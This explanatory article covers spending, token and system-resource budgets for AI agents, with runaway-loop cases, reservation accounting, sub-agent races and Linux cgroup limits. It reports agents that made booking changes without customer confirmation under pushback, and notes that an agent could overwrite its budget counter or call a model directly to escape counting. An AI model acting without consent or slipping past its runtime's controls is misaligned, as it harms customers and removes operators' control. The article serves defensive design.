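# Resource and risk budgets for autonomous AI agents, and how an agent should stop when one runs out

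## What a budget for an AI agent is, and what goes wrong without one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. A person sets the goal, such as reconciling a ledger or repairing a faulty program, but the agent decides how many steps to take, so nobody can tell from the request alone how much a run will use. A budget is an explicit limit on the computation, memory, network traffic, tool calls or money that a run may use, and software outside the agent enforces it.

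Budgets are much older than AI agents. Operating systems have capped the processor time and memory of programs for decades, and companies cap what an employee may charge to a card. Both kinds of cap are relevant to an agent, because it is a program that can repeat itself thousands of times an hour and often has access to services that charge for each use.

### How the loop runs

The software around the model, which carries out its actions and can refuse them, goes by the name of the runtime. One pass through the loop, or turn, goes like this:

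1. The runtime assembles a text from its instructions, the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. It sends that text to the model. Providers measure and bill the text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one.
3. The model returns either a final answer or a request for an action, such as running a command, opening a web page or calling a paid service.
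4. The runtime carries out the action or refuses it.
5. The runtime adds the request and its result to the record and goes back to the first step.

This bare loop ends only when the model gives a final answer in step 3. If a tool keeps failing, the model may keep proposing repairs, and nothing in the loop counts the attempts.

It is hard to predict whether an agent will finish, mainly because its next step depends on a model whose output varies between runs, and on databases and websites that the developer may not control. There is also a theoretical limit, known as the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936: no procedure can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program eventually stops. This limit matters less in practice because it still allows correct predictions about particular programs.

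A budget makes the prediction unnecessary. If each turn uses up at least one unit of a budget of N units, and nothing refills it, the loop makes at most N turns whatever the model returns. (Each single action needs a time limit too, or the run could hang inside one turn.)

### Why the later turns cost more

A language model retains nothing between calls, so in the simplest design the runtime resends the whole record at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first turn sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and turn number k sends 2,000 × k. Over n turns the total input is

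2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 2,000 × n × (n + 1) / 2.

For 50 turns, the total is 2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 2.55 million tokens. For 100 turns, it is 10.1 million, about four times as many for twice the turns. The record is only 200,000 tokens long at the end of the 100-turn run, so the other 9.9 million come from processing the same tokens again.

Providers reduce this cost with caching. They store the processed form of the beginning of a text and charge less for those tokens when the next call begins the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price and storage is free. Of the 2.55 million input tokens in the 50-turn run, 100,000 are new and 2.45 million are repeats, so the input costs as much as 345,000 tokens at the normal price. The input for the 100-turn run costs as much as 1.19 million. Caching cuts both bills by well over 80%, but the longer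 run still costs about three and a half times as much as the shorter one.

This acceleration eventually ends, because every model has a maximum length of text it can take in. Near that length, the runtime has to drop or summarise older material, and from then on each turn costs roughly the same. The bill then grows at a steady rate, but still has no upper limit.

### The accounting agent that ran up $50,000

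A case from September 2026 shows how quickly an agent can overspend, even with no attacker involved. It comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a special report by Google's security-consulting business. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to a paid service in less than an hour. The loop resulted in about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions that were under way.

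*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) attributes more details to the same Mandiant report, though Help Net Security's article has none of them. In this account, a global financial-services company had set the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and had given it direct read and write access to its internal billing databases. The agent met a corrupted null value, a field that should mark missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, and each attempt triggered more paid calls.

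The company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the invoice, and Churchill writes for a firm that runs its own fleet of agents and recommends its own way of controlling them. Still, the figures are plausible. They imply at least 250 calls a minute at an average cost of roughly $3.30 each, which is high for one call but possible for a large model that reads a long record every time. The agent had an unsolvable task and no limit on attempts, and neither account suggests an unusual malfunction.

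### Budgets, rate limits, alerts and permissions

Companies that deploy agents usually already have some controls that are easy to mistake for a budget. The accounting case is a useful test of the difference, though the sums below are simple extrapolations from its two published totals.

A rate limit restricts consumption per unit of time. If the company had allowed 60 calls a minute, the same 15,000 calls would have taken a little over four hours instead of less than one, and the bill would have been the same. The delay helps because it gives someone time to notice. But a rate limit doesn't cap the total, and if the slower loop had run overnight or over a weekend, it could have cost more than the fast one did.

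An alert tells someone that spending has passed a set level, but it doesn't stop the run. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, every ten minutes between the alert and a person's reaction would have added about $8,000. Churchill objects to dashboards and weekly cost reports because the run is over by the time anyone reads them. That seems right for fast loops, but for a run that wastes $20 a day, an alert is adequate and easier to set up.

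A permission determines whether an agent may take an action, but not how often. The accounting agent presumably had permission to call the paid service, so a permission check would have allowed both the first call and the fifteen-thousandth.

A budget limits the total. If the runtime had checked a $500 cap before each call, the run would have ended after about 150 calls, in well under a minute. An agent with write access to live billing records could still damage many of them in that many calls. A narrower permission is a better remedy for that harm, such as allowing the agent only to propose corrections that a person then applies. Churchill recommends both measures, and neither replaces the other.

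One budget can't substitute for another, because a run can stay well within one limit and still exceed a second. An agent that waits all night for a slow job uses hardly any tokens but a lot of time, and a single permitted download can fill a disk.

| Budget | What it limits | Usual units |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Work by the model and the processor | Tokens, turns, processor-seconds |
| Memory | Data that the run holds or stores | Bytes |
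| Network | Traffic in and out | Bytes, requests |
| Tools | Use of each tool | Calls |
| Money | Spending on anything with a price | Dollars |
| Risk | Harm to which the agent's actions may expose others | Estimated harm, for instance expected dollars of loss |

The last row is the odd one out. A runtime can count tokens and bytes, whereas somebody has to estimate harm.

### Sixty-three overruns in public records

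The broadest collection of similar failures comes from *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, including LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI. Khan started with projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough mark of popularity, and kept those that either offered a setting for budgets, costs or token limits or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway spending. Searching their trackers for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidate issues. Khan kept the 110 that had a described mechanism, a stated loss or an acknowledgement from the framework's maintainers.

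Khan counts 63 of the 110 as confirmed overruns, reported by users between 2023 and 2026. In another 28, a maintainer conceded that the framework lacked a working budget mechanism. Fourteen are requests for such a mechanism, and five are borderline. The 28 concessions are in some ways as informative as the 63 incidents, because maintainers have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

How solid are these classifications? A second rater, who had not seen the first set of labels, sorted the issues again into four classes: bugs that the framework had fixed, bugs still open, statements by maintainers, and feature requests. The two raters agreed on 89.4% of 113 pairs of ratings. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, and Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this purpose, takes the luck out:

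κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Given how often each label occurs, chance alone would produce about 35% agreement, so κ ≈ (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35). Khan's exact figure is 0.837, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

That figure does not support the count of 63 confirmed incidents, because the raters applied the four labels and Khan decided separately which incidents were "confirmed". 82 issues carry one of the two bug labels, but only 63 count as confirmed. Khan also concedes that the boundary between an open bug and a feature request is the weakest point of the scheme. Many issues have titles like "Can we control X?", which could be either. It seems safest to read 63 as "several dozen".

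The two raters agreed much less about causes. Khan sorted the 110 issues into eight mechanisms, for which the raters' kappa was only 0.44. Retry loops like the accounting agent's form the largest group, with 27 issues in 12 frameworks. Poor visibility of costs accounts for 22 issues, a growing record like the one worked out above for 13, and an agent that hands work to several others for 11. With agreement this low, another pair of raters could easily produce a different ranking, and Khan calls the eight-way division exploratory. The raters identified poor visibility of costs most consistently, with a kappa of 0.78.

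The catalogue shows that independent teams writing different software ran into the same kind of failure. It does not show how often this happens. Khan chose projects partly because their trackers mentioned overruns, so the count was bound to be high. Nobody knows how many runs went well in the same period, so the count of 63 cannot be turned into a failure rate.

To see how much the selection mattered, Khan took another 20 projects ranked by popularity alone, with no keyword filter, and read 186 of their issues. Twelve of the projects had at least one qualifying case, and the main mechanisms appeared again. This somewhat eases the concern about selection, but a single person did the coding and read only the title and first comment for more than half of the cases. The result also counts projects, so it doesn't show what share of runs overspend.

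The sums in the catalogue are mostly modest. The largest single loss, about $2,150, dominates the total but is far below the accounting agent's $50,000. Public trackers probably miss the worst cases, since a company that loses that much has little reason to post the details on GitHub. Khan's sample also leaves out closed commercial platforms. The same paper presents a budget library that Khan built, so Khan has some stake in the problem being real, although anyone can read the underlying issue reports.

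### What developers have in place

There is little evidence on the limits developers use in practice. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM, each from a different product team and each with experience reducing risks in an agent that customers or staff use. In sessions of about an hour, each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls against each.

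The controls included human oversight, restrictions on actions, access control, validation of results and the cleaning of sensitive data. Most of these govern what an agent may do and do little to limit how much it does. The developers described the controls as immature and lacked reliable ways to test whether they worked. Many of the controls also reduced the autonomy that was the team's reason for building an agent.

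Developers commonly wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, the instructions that the model reads. Eight of the 35 said they were concerned that agents break such rules, and one concluded that the constraints on the agent "are not really constraints". An agent can also break a spending limit that is written only in its prompt, which is the main argument for enforcing the limit in the runtime.

All 35 worked for one large company with an internal AI ethics board and its own governance tools, so other companies may well do worse. Lee and colleagues also found that developers acted on a risk when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption or a client's needs, but hesitated over measures that delayed the product or made it less valuable. A budget could prompt either response, because it prevents the $50,000 invoice but also cuts off runs that would have succeeded if the cap is too low.

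## Counting, reserving and dividing a budget

A runtime can check a budget before or after each action. Suppose a run has a cap of $1.00 and has spent $0.92, and its next model call could cost up to $0.10. A runtime that checks afterwards makes the call because spending is still below the cap, then adds the cost, which can bring the total to $1.02 before the run stops. A runtime that checks beforehand adds the call's maximum cost to the $0.92, gets $1.02 and refuses the call.

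Overshoot, or spending beyond the cap, hardly matters when it is two cents, but it can be as large as the cost of the most expensive single action. It multiplies when several agents share a budget and act at the same time.

### Reserve, act, settle

The method that checks beforehand goes through the same steps for every action:

1. The runtime estimates the highest cost the action could have.
2. It adds this estimate to what the run has already spent and to any amounts it is still holding for actions in progress. If the sum exceeds the cap, it refuses the action.
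3. Otherwise it sets the estimated amount aside. This is the reservation.
4. It carries out the action.
5. It replaces the reservation with the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget. This is settlement.

If a run has spent $0.60 of a $1.00 budget and reserves $0.10 for a call that costs $0.04, settlement brings the total spent to $0.64 and leaves $0.36.

This keeps a run within its cap because step 2 never lets settled costs plus open reservations exceed the cap. Settlement can't raise that sum either, as long as each action costs no more than the amount reserved for it. For model calls, Khan breaks this requirement into four main conditions: the runtime must not underestimate the input, the provider must respect the limit on answer length, prices must stay the same during the run, and the provider must report usage truthfully.

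Khan compared the two methods on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a cap of $0.02. Three setups, built on the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps. Two others tracked dollars but checked them after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, while Khan's own library, which reserves budget before each call, never did. The model ran at temperature zero, which makes its output almost identical each time, so Khan accepts that each set of 30 runs amounts to roughly one observation. The library also stayed within the cap in a further 160 runs at four different temperatures, which are better evidence.

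Step limits did worst in these comparisons. With a cap of $0.0054 and a model that gave long answers, one step limit let spending reach 1,395% of the cap, because it didn't restrict how much each step cost. The better method needs little code. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same cost estimates did as well as Khan's whole library.

### Estimating the cost of a model call

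The runtime has the input text before it makes a call, so it can count the input tokens or at least work out an upper bound, but it cannot know how long the answer will be. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes a framework for limiting what agents consume, treats it as a basic restriction that a call's token use is unknown until the call returns. Ye and Tan conclude that a budget cannot stop a single call that uses many tokens and mainly protects against a long series of such calls.

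That seems a little too pessimistic, because the caller can usually set a maximum length for the answer. If the provider enforces it, the highest possible cost is

input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price.

The $0.10 call in the opening example has 20,000 input tokens at $2.50 per million and a maximum of 5,000 output tokens at $10 per million, which come to $0.05 each. With $0.08 left, the runtime could also lower the maximum to 3,000 output tokens, and the call would fit exactly. However, the answer may then be cut off, and the provider charges for an incomplete tool request even though the agent can't use it.

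*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a Python library that restricts an agent to a permitted order of steps, uses a version of this idea by limiting the next answer to the number of tokens left in the budget. This reduces the overshoot but doesn't prevent it if the budget also counts input, as a provider's bill does. If 5,000 tokens are left and the agent has to resend a record of 20,000, the next call could use 25,000.

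Hidden reasoning makes the estimate much harder. Many models produce a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer, and providers bill for those tokens too. Khan puts them at 5 to 50 times the visible output and states that the usual output limit does not cover them. That may not be true of every provider and setting, so whoever sets the cap has to check what the limit includes. If it covers only the visible output, reserving 1,000 output tokens at $10 per million sets aside one cent for an answer that might cost 51 cents.

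Some providers offer a separate limit on reasoning tokens, and Khan recommends reserving the full limit for each call. At $15 per million tokens, a limit of 1,024 adds about 1.5 cents to each reservation. On calls with extended reasoning, Khan observed that the resulting reservations were 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

Settlement can go wrong because the runtime relies on the provider's usage report for the actual cost. Khan cites four bug reports from one framework, Pydantic AI, about missing or incorrect usage data. The final count may also be missing if someone cancels an answer halfway through.

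Khan used 1,000 pairs of reservations and costs from real calls to simulate providers that under-report usage. With truthful reports, none of 1,000 sessions overshot. When the provider reported half the true usage, 666 did, and spending exceeded the cap by 13.9% on average. When it reported a fifth, every session overshot, by an average of about 138%. Checking the count against the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 22.9%, though 593 sessions still went over. A runtime could avoid relying on usage reports by treating every reservation as spent and never returning the unused part, but it would use up the budget several times faster.

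### The price of caution

A reservation that is too high can block a call that would have fit within the budget. Khan's default estimator, which uses the request's length in bytes as a stand-in for tokens and adds a safety margin, reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. An adaptive estimator reserves about 2.1 times the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the input tokens brings the ratio close to 1, but each count takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds, which adds roughly 50 to 90 seconds to a run of 50 calls.

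The first two figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the adaptive estimator, because its 2.11 is a median, while the upper end of the default range corresponds to a mean of 6.20. The default's median over 5,190 calls was 2.51, so a small number of very high reservations pulled up its mean. Khan also reports that calls used 47.5% of the reserved money with the adaptive estimator, up from 25.5% with the default, which is still a clear improvement.

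When one agent makes one call at a time, overestimates do little harm until the budget is nearly empty, because settlement returns the excess after every call. In Khan's pilot with Rig, an agent framework used in live products, a run capped at $0.05 completed 22 of 40 tasks and was refused the other 18 after spending $0.0404. Calls cost about $0.0018 on average, but reservations averaged 5.64 times actual cost, or roughly $0.0104. The remaining $0.0096 was too little for the next reservation, although it would have covered about five more calls of average cost.

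Almost a fifth of that budget was unusable. The same calls under a $5 cap would leave about a cent unused, so the problem mostly affects small budgets. It also arises when many calls run in parallel, because all their reservations are held at the same time. Twenty such calls would reserve about 21 cents but spend less than 4 cents.

When the cap is lower than the estimated cost of the first call, the agent never starts. This happened in one of Khan's comparisons, where the library stayed within $0.0054 by allowing no calls. Staying within budget therefore means little unless the agent also got some work done.

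### Keeping the counter away from the agent

The runtime has to keep the count somewhere the agent cannot change it. An agent that can run commands can overwrite a count stored in its working directory, perhaps by accident while cleaning up files. The runtime should also hold the key to the provider's account, because an agent with the key can write a script that calls the model directly, and the runtime won't count those calls.

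A limit written only into the prompt is weaker still. Sikaroudi tested a comparable rule in 50 simulated airline tasks, instructing the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. The simulated customers were told to push back with remarks such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent running on GPT-4.1 made changes without a "yes" in 13 of the 50 tasks, and one running on Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 29 of 128 runs. Concordat withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer agreed, and its agents made no unconfirmed changes.

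That zero follows from the design, because Concordat and the scoring used the same test for a "yes". The ordinary agent's failures are more informative. With cooperative customers, it broke the rule in none of the 50 tasks on Haiku, so a rule in a prompt can look reliable until the agent is under pressure to break it. Sikaroudi tested confirmations, not spending, but an agent close to finishing an expensive task may well be under similar pressure.

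The counter should also survive a restart. A count held only in a program's working memory goes back to zero when the program crashes, so an agent that crashes and restarts ten times could spend its budget ten times. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that stores reservations in a database for this reason. Its agents may write their own tools and start further agents, but each new tool must go through the same checks as the old ones. The design still relies on trustworthy database administrators, who could alter the count directly.

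### Settling an action whose outcome is unknown

A connection to a paid service can drop after the runtime sends a request but before the answer arrives. The service may have done the work and charged for it, or it may never have received the request. If the runtime retries without checking, the company could pay twice.

In Agent libOS, the runtime records the intended action and reserves budget for it before sending anything. If it finds no record after a crash, it sent nothing. If it finds a record and can establish that the request never went out, it cancels the reservation. Otherwise, it treats the outcome as unknown and counts the full reserved amount as used, unless it has a better measurement. It does not repeat the action automatically.

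For a $0.10 reservation, this could charge the budget $0.10 for a request that cost $0.04 or nothing. Overcharging the budget doesn't risk exceeding the cap, but an agent on a poor connection could exhaust its budget while achieving very little. Khan's library also keeps the whole reservation when a call fails.

Zhang distinguishes these counts from a bill. In Agent libOS, one model call may include several attempts to reach the provider, and the runtime makes one reservation for all of them. If the provider charges for more than one attempt, the invoice can include more calls than the runtime counted. A settlement can also fail after the action has succeeded. The action then stands, and the reservation stays open until the runtime resolves it during recovery.

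### Sharing a budget among sub-agents

An agent can start sub-agents to do parts of its work. Suppose five sub-agents share a budget with $0.30 left, and each is about to make a call that costs $0.20. All five read the counter before any has recorded its spending, so each finds enough money left and goes ahead. Together they spend $1.00 and overshoot the budget by $0.70.

This mistake is easy to miss because each of those checks was correct when it was made. Programmers call it a race because the result depends on which step happens first. The fix is to make the check and the reservation one indivisible step, usually with a lock that lets only one sub-agent use the counter at a time. The first sub-agent then reserves $0.20, which leaves $0.10, and the other four are refused. The lock covers only the reservation, so calls that fit the budget can still run in parallel.

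Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents, 30 times for each version of the code. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

| Version | Cap | Sub-agents that acted | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock (Python) | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Python) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares (Rust) | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
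| Separate shares (Rust) | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock (Rust) | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

None of the three disciplined versions, one of which was run at two caps, ever exceeded its cap. Spending in the last row is so low because that version used a much shorter prompt. As in Khan's other comparison, the model ran at temperature zero, so the table demonstrates a mechanism but is not an estimate of how often real systems fail.

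In the third row, each sub-agent needed to reserve 31 but received only 20, an equal share of 60. The budget held because none of them could do anything. The five sub-agents above would also be unable to do anything if each received its own $0.06.

Rust is a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses a value after passing it to another part of the program. Khan's library applies this check to budgets, so the compiler reports an error before the program runs if the code copies a budget or spends it twice. The Python lock works just as well, but only if the programmer remembers to use it. Since none of the 21 frameworks in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust, the lock is the more practical remedy for most existing agents.

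Giving each sub-agent a separate share of the budget stops one from using up everything, but money can go unused in one share while another runs out. A common pot avoids this but is less fair. In the Rig pilot, four sub-agents drawing on one $0.05 pot got 11, 6, 4 and 2 calls, depending on which requested calls first.

Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the company's agent software, describes a named budget as one allowance shared by all the agents that refer to it. If each sub-agent received its own copy, a run could spend the cap multiplied by the number of sub-agents. Agents that need separate allowances get budgets with different names, and the whole run can also have a limit.

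Ye and Tan propose that the parent agent keep 10–15% of the budget in a common pool for coordination and surprises, divide the rest among its sub-agents, and add whatever a finished sub-agent has left over to the pool. With 100,000 tokens, a 10% reserve and three sub-agents, each sub-agent gets 30,000. If the first finishes after using 18,000, its remaining 12,000 tokens bring the pool from 10,000 to 22,000.

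When sub-agents start sub-agents of their own, the limits have to hold at every level. Zhang counts the cost of each action against the budgets of the agent that takes it and every agent above it. A sub-agent with $1.00 of its own still can't spend $0.20 if the run as a whole has only $0.15 left.

A coding error can defeat a correct rule for dividing a budget. In Sikaroudi's Concordat, an agent that hands work to another agent also gives it part of its budget, so the two cannot spend the same money. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with $1.00 could give a child agent −$5.00 and be left with $6.00. A check on the total would not have caught this, because the two budgets still added up to $1.00. The same version let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults and accepts only finite, non-negative amounts.

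### The Agent Contracts framework

Ye and Tan built a more general framework around budgets and division. They start from a reported case in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, at a cost of $47,000. Their remedy is a contract that someone draws up before an agent starts. It has seven parts, which they write as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

- **I**, the input the agent receives
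- **O**, the form and minimum quality of its output
- **S**, the skills and tools it may use
- **R**, the limits on each resource, such as tokens, calls and dollars
- **T**, the starting time and the longest permitted duration
- **Φ**, the criteria for success, each with a weight
- **Ψ**, the conditions that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded

An active contract ends in one of four states. It is *fulfilled* if the weighted criteria reach a set threshold, *violated* if the agent reaches a resource limit first, *expired* if time runs out, and *terminated* if someone cancels it. An agent that finishes its work with its last token meets the conditions for both *fulfilled* and *violated*, so the software has to check them in a fixed order. Because the end states are distinct, a log can show whether a run stopped before finishing its work.

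If a parent agent has a budget B and gives its sub-agents allowances b₁, b₂ and so on, a conservation rule requires that b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B for every resource.

In Ye and Tan's code review experiment, the largest of their four, one agent wrote code, and a second tested it and either approved it or asked for changes. The agents worked through 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without.

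| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Permitted iterations | 6 | 3 |
| Mean tokens used | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean iterations used | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The token limit does not appear to have caused the 90% saving in tokens, because the published variance implies that no run reached it. A single run of 50,000 tokens would by itself have produced a variance of over 30 million in the contract arm, and Ye and Tan report 10.1 million. The two arms also differed in the number of permitted iterations, and only the agents with a contract received running updates on what they had used. The saving must have come from the limits on iterations and calls, from the updates, or from some combination of these, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

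It also does not show that contracts save tokens without reducing the number of problems solved. The agents solved 42 problems without a contract and 37 with one. The p-value of 0.13 means that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in eight if contracts made no difference. Ye and Tan correctly call this not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to exclude a real loss. If the p-value comes from a standard test for paired results, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 2. Some users would accept that risk because the tokens used per solved problem fell from about 57,700 to 6,500, while others would value the five lost solutions more than the tokens saved.

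The second experiment tested the conservation rule on a research pipeline. Three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics, with allowances totalling at most 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report no violations in any trial, but one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000.

Both statements are true because the software applied the rule to allowances when the parent handed them out. The allowance of 40,000 tokens fit within the total, so the rule held. The agent exceeded its allowance later, and the software detected this and halted the agent only when consumption was already 40% over. Elsewhere in the paper, Ye and Tan state the rule in terms of actual consumption, which the trial would break only if the three agents together used more than 100,000 tokens. The result therefore shows that the software added up allowances correctly and could halt an agent, but not that agents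 stayed within their allowances.

The variance in report quality was also 26.7 times lower with contracts. Most of that difference came from one disastrous run without a contract, and when Ye and Tan left that run out, the ratio fell to 1.4.

In the third experiment, agents tried 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract that traded quality against speed. They solved 70% of the puzzles under an "urgent" contract, which allowed 30 seconds and no extended reasoning. They solved 76% under an "economical" contract, which allowed 60 seconds and a little reasoning, and 86% under a "balanced" contract, which allowed 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning.

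The extra time may explain most of the gain under the balanced contract, with the additional reasoning contributing little, though Ye and Tan see the result as a trade between resources and quality. Under the urgent contract, 26% of attempts ran out of time, against 10% under the balanced one. If each of those counts as a failure, the agents solved 35 of the 37 puzzles they finished under the urgent contract and 43 of 45 under the balanced one, practically the same rate.

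**Crisis messages.** The last experiment is the smallest, with 24 urgent communication tasks. Agents with a quality threshold and a limit on iterations used 23% fewer tokens, and the difference in quality was not significant. In one case, an agent without a contract kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while its counterpart with a contract finished. This shows that a limit can sometimes enable an agent to finish a task as well as reduce token use.

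### Provider, gateway or runtime

The three main places to enforce a budget for model calls are the provider that runs the model, a gateway (a server that passes on model calls from many programs), and the agent's own runtime.

| Place | What it can limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Everything charged to one account, and the length of a single answer | Other providers and most tools; differences between agents on the same account |
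| Gateway | All model calls that pass through it, to any provider | Calls that go around it, and tools that don't use it |
| Runtime | Every action in a run, including tools and sub-agents | Other copies of the runtime, and programs with their own key |

Khan considers provider limits the strongest within their range, because no mistake in the customer's own software can bypass them. OpenAI, for instance, offers spending limits for an organisation, and Anthropic for a workspace. But these limits are coarse. If fifty agents share an account and one gets stuck in a loop, it can use up the whole allowance and stop the other forty-nine.

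A gateway can set a limit for each agent across several providers if it can identify which agent sent each request. It may not reserve money in advance. In Khan's first comparison, the LiteLLM gateway was one of the two setups that tracked dollars but checked them only after each call. Khan also describes ATXP, a payment gateway that gives each agent a wallet and rejects further requests once the wallet is empty. ATXP can't stop a request that is already on its way.

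Limits in the runtime are the easiest to obtain, but they are often not limits on money. Ye and Tan surveyed eight agent frameworks and found that all offered a maximum number of iterations and a timeout, and most fully supported token limits. By their account, none had a budget in dollars. The runtime is the best place for reservations because it handles each agent's actions before they run and can cover tools as well as model calls. Its main weakness is that each copy of the runtime counts only its own spending, so ten servers that each enforce a $1 cap can allow $10 in total. Preventing this requires a shared service that hands out reservations to all the servers, which Khan outlines but has not tested in production.

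It makes sense to combine a tight budget in the runtime with a looser one at the provider. The runtime stops an ordinary loop early, and the provider's limit catches any usage the runtime failed to count.

Docker's software offers a simple runtime budget. Users can set limits in dollars, tokens and working time, but there is no limit by default. The software checks between turns, so a run can exceed its cap by whatever the turn in progress uses. If several sub-agents are working at once, each could add one such turn to the overrun. The documentation's sample message shows a run that stopped at $0.0312 under a limit of $0.0300, and Docker advises users to leave some headroom.

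A more serious gap concerns models without a known price, such as one that a company runs on its own servers. Docker's software displays a warning but adds nothing to the dollar count for these models, so a run that uses only them will never reach its dollar cap. The user can enter a price by hand or also set a token limit, which works without a price.

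## Limits on processor time, memory, storage and network

A runtime that counts tool calls counts testing a program as one call, even though that call may start forty other programs, fill 4 GB of memory and run for ten minutes. The operating system has to limit this consumption because it allocates processor time and memory.

On Linux, the usual mechanism is the control group, or cgroup, which is a set of processes (running programs). The kernel, the core of the operating system, measures and limits their combined resource use. A runtime usually runs an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, and sets the limits on the sandbox's cgroup. The table shows the main settings documented in *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015). All of them are off until someone sets a number.

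| Setting | What it limits | What the kernel does at the limit | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| cpu.max | Processor time per short period | Pauses the processes until the next period | A slow command |
| memory.high | Memory in use | Slows the processes and tries to free memory | A slow command, sometimes extremely slow |
| memory.max | Memory in use | Kills a process if it can't free enough | A command that ends abruptly, often without an explanation |
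| pids.max | Processes and threads at one time | Refuses to start another | An error such as "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| io.max | Disk reads and writes per second | Delays them | A slow command |

Only memory.max terminates anything. The limit on processes makes a new one fail to start, and the other three slow the work down.

The processor setting takes two numbers. For example, "200000 100000" allows 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 microseconds, which is equivalent to two processor cores running constantly. This limits the rate of use but doesn't cap the total, so a stuck program could use 48 processor-hours a day indefinitely. To enforce a total, the runtime has to read the kernel's running count of processor time and stop the run when the count reaches that total. If it reads the count every ten seconds, a run on two cores can exceed the total by up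 to 20 processor-seconds.

A memory limit restricts how much a program can hold at once. Memory that the program frees can be used again, so the budget doesn't run down as money does. Heo recommends memory.high when a separate program watches the group, because slowing the group's processes gives that program time to grant more memory or end the work. A somewhat higher memory.max provides a hard limit as a backstop. The number of processes also needs a limit, because a program that keeps starting copies of itself can use up all the available process numbers before it reaches any memory limit.

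### One limit for the whole task

If each process may use 1 GB, an agent that starts ten of them can use 10 GB. *Resource containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) described this problem on web servers. Operating systems used the process both to isolate programs from each other and to track resource use. The paper proposed tracking resource use with a separate unit, the resource container, which covers everything used for one activity regardless of how many processes take part.

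Banga and colleagues tested this on a server that delivered stored pages and started a separate process for each page it had to compute. Each process needed about two seconds of processor time. With four running, the main server got only 40% of the processor and delivered stored pages at 44% of its maximum rate. The researchers then placed all the page-computing processes under one parent container, capped at 30% of the processor in one test and 10% in another. The processes' combined use stayed almost exactly at the cap as the number of requests grew.

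Control groups work on the same principle. A new process starts in its parent's group, and a group nested inside another can't exceed the outer group's limits. An agent therefore can't raise its memory limit by starting more programs, as long as it can't write to the files that set the limits.

The kernel does not charge the agent's group for work that outside programs do on its behalf. If the agent sends a heavy query to a shared database, the kernel charges the database's own group. Banga and colleagues let one process pass its container to another, so that the database could charge the work to whoever requested it. With control groups, the database would have to move a process into the agent's group and back. Heo discourages this because moving is slow and memory already in use stays charged to the old group. Setting a time limit on queries in the database is simpler.

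### What agents' tools consume

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, taken while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code worked on software repair tasks with no resource limits. It covers 144 runs, 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset of the same tasks. Processor use averaged only 7.6% of one core with GLM and 13.2% with Haiku. Memory use started at about 185 MB and jumped, typically to between 500 MB and 2 GB, for a second or two at a time when the agent ran tests or installed software.

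These spikes make it hard to choose a fixed memory limit. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB, a ratio of 15.4. A limit set at the peak leaves over 90% of the memory idle almost all the time, while one set near the average kills the run. Past runs are a poor guide to the right limit, since peaks ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks, and even three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. Repeated attempts can also leave up to 502 MB of memory occupied, so a limit that was high enough for the first test run may kill a later one. These measurements all come from one agent program and one collection of tasks.

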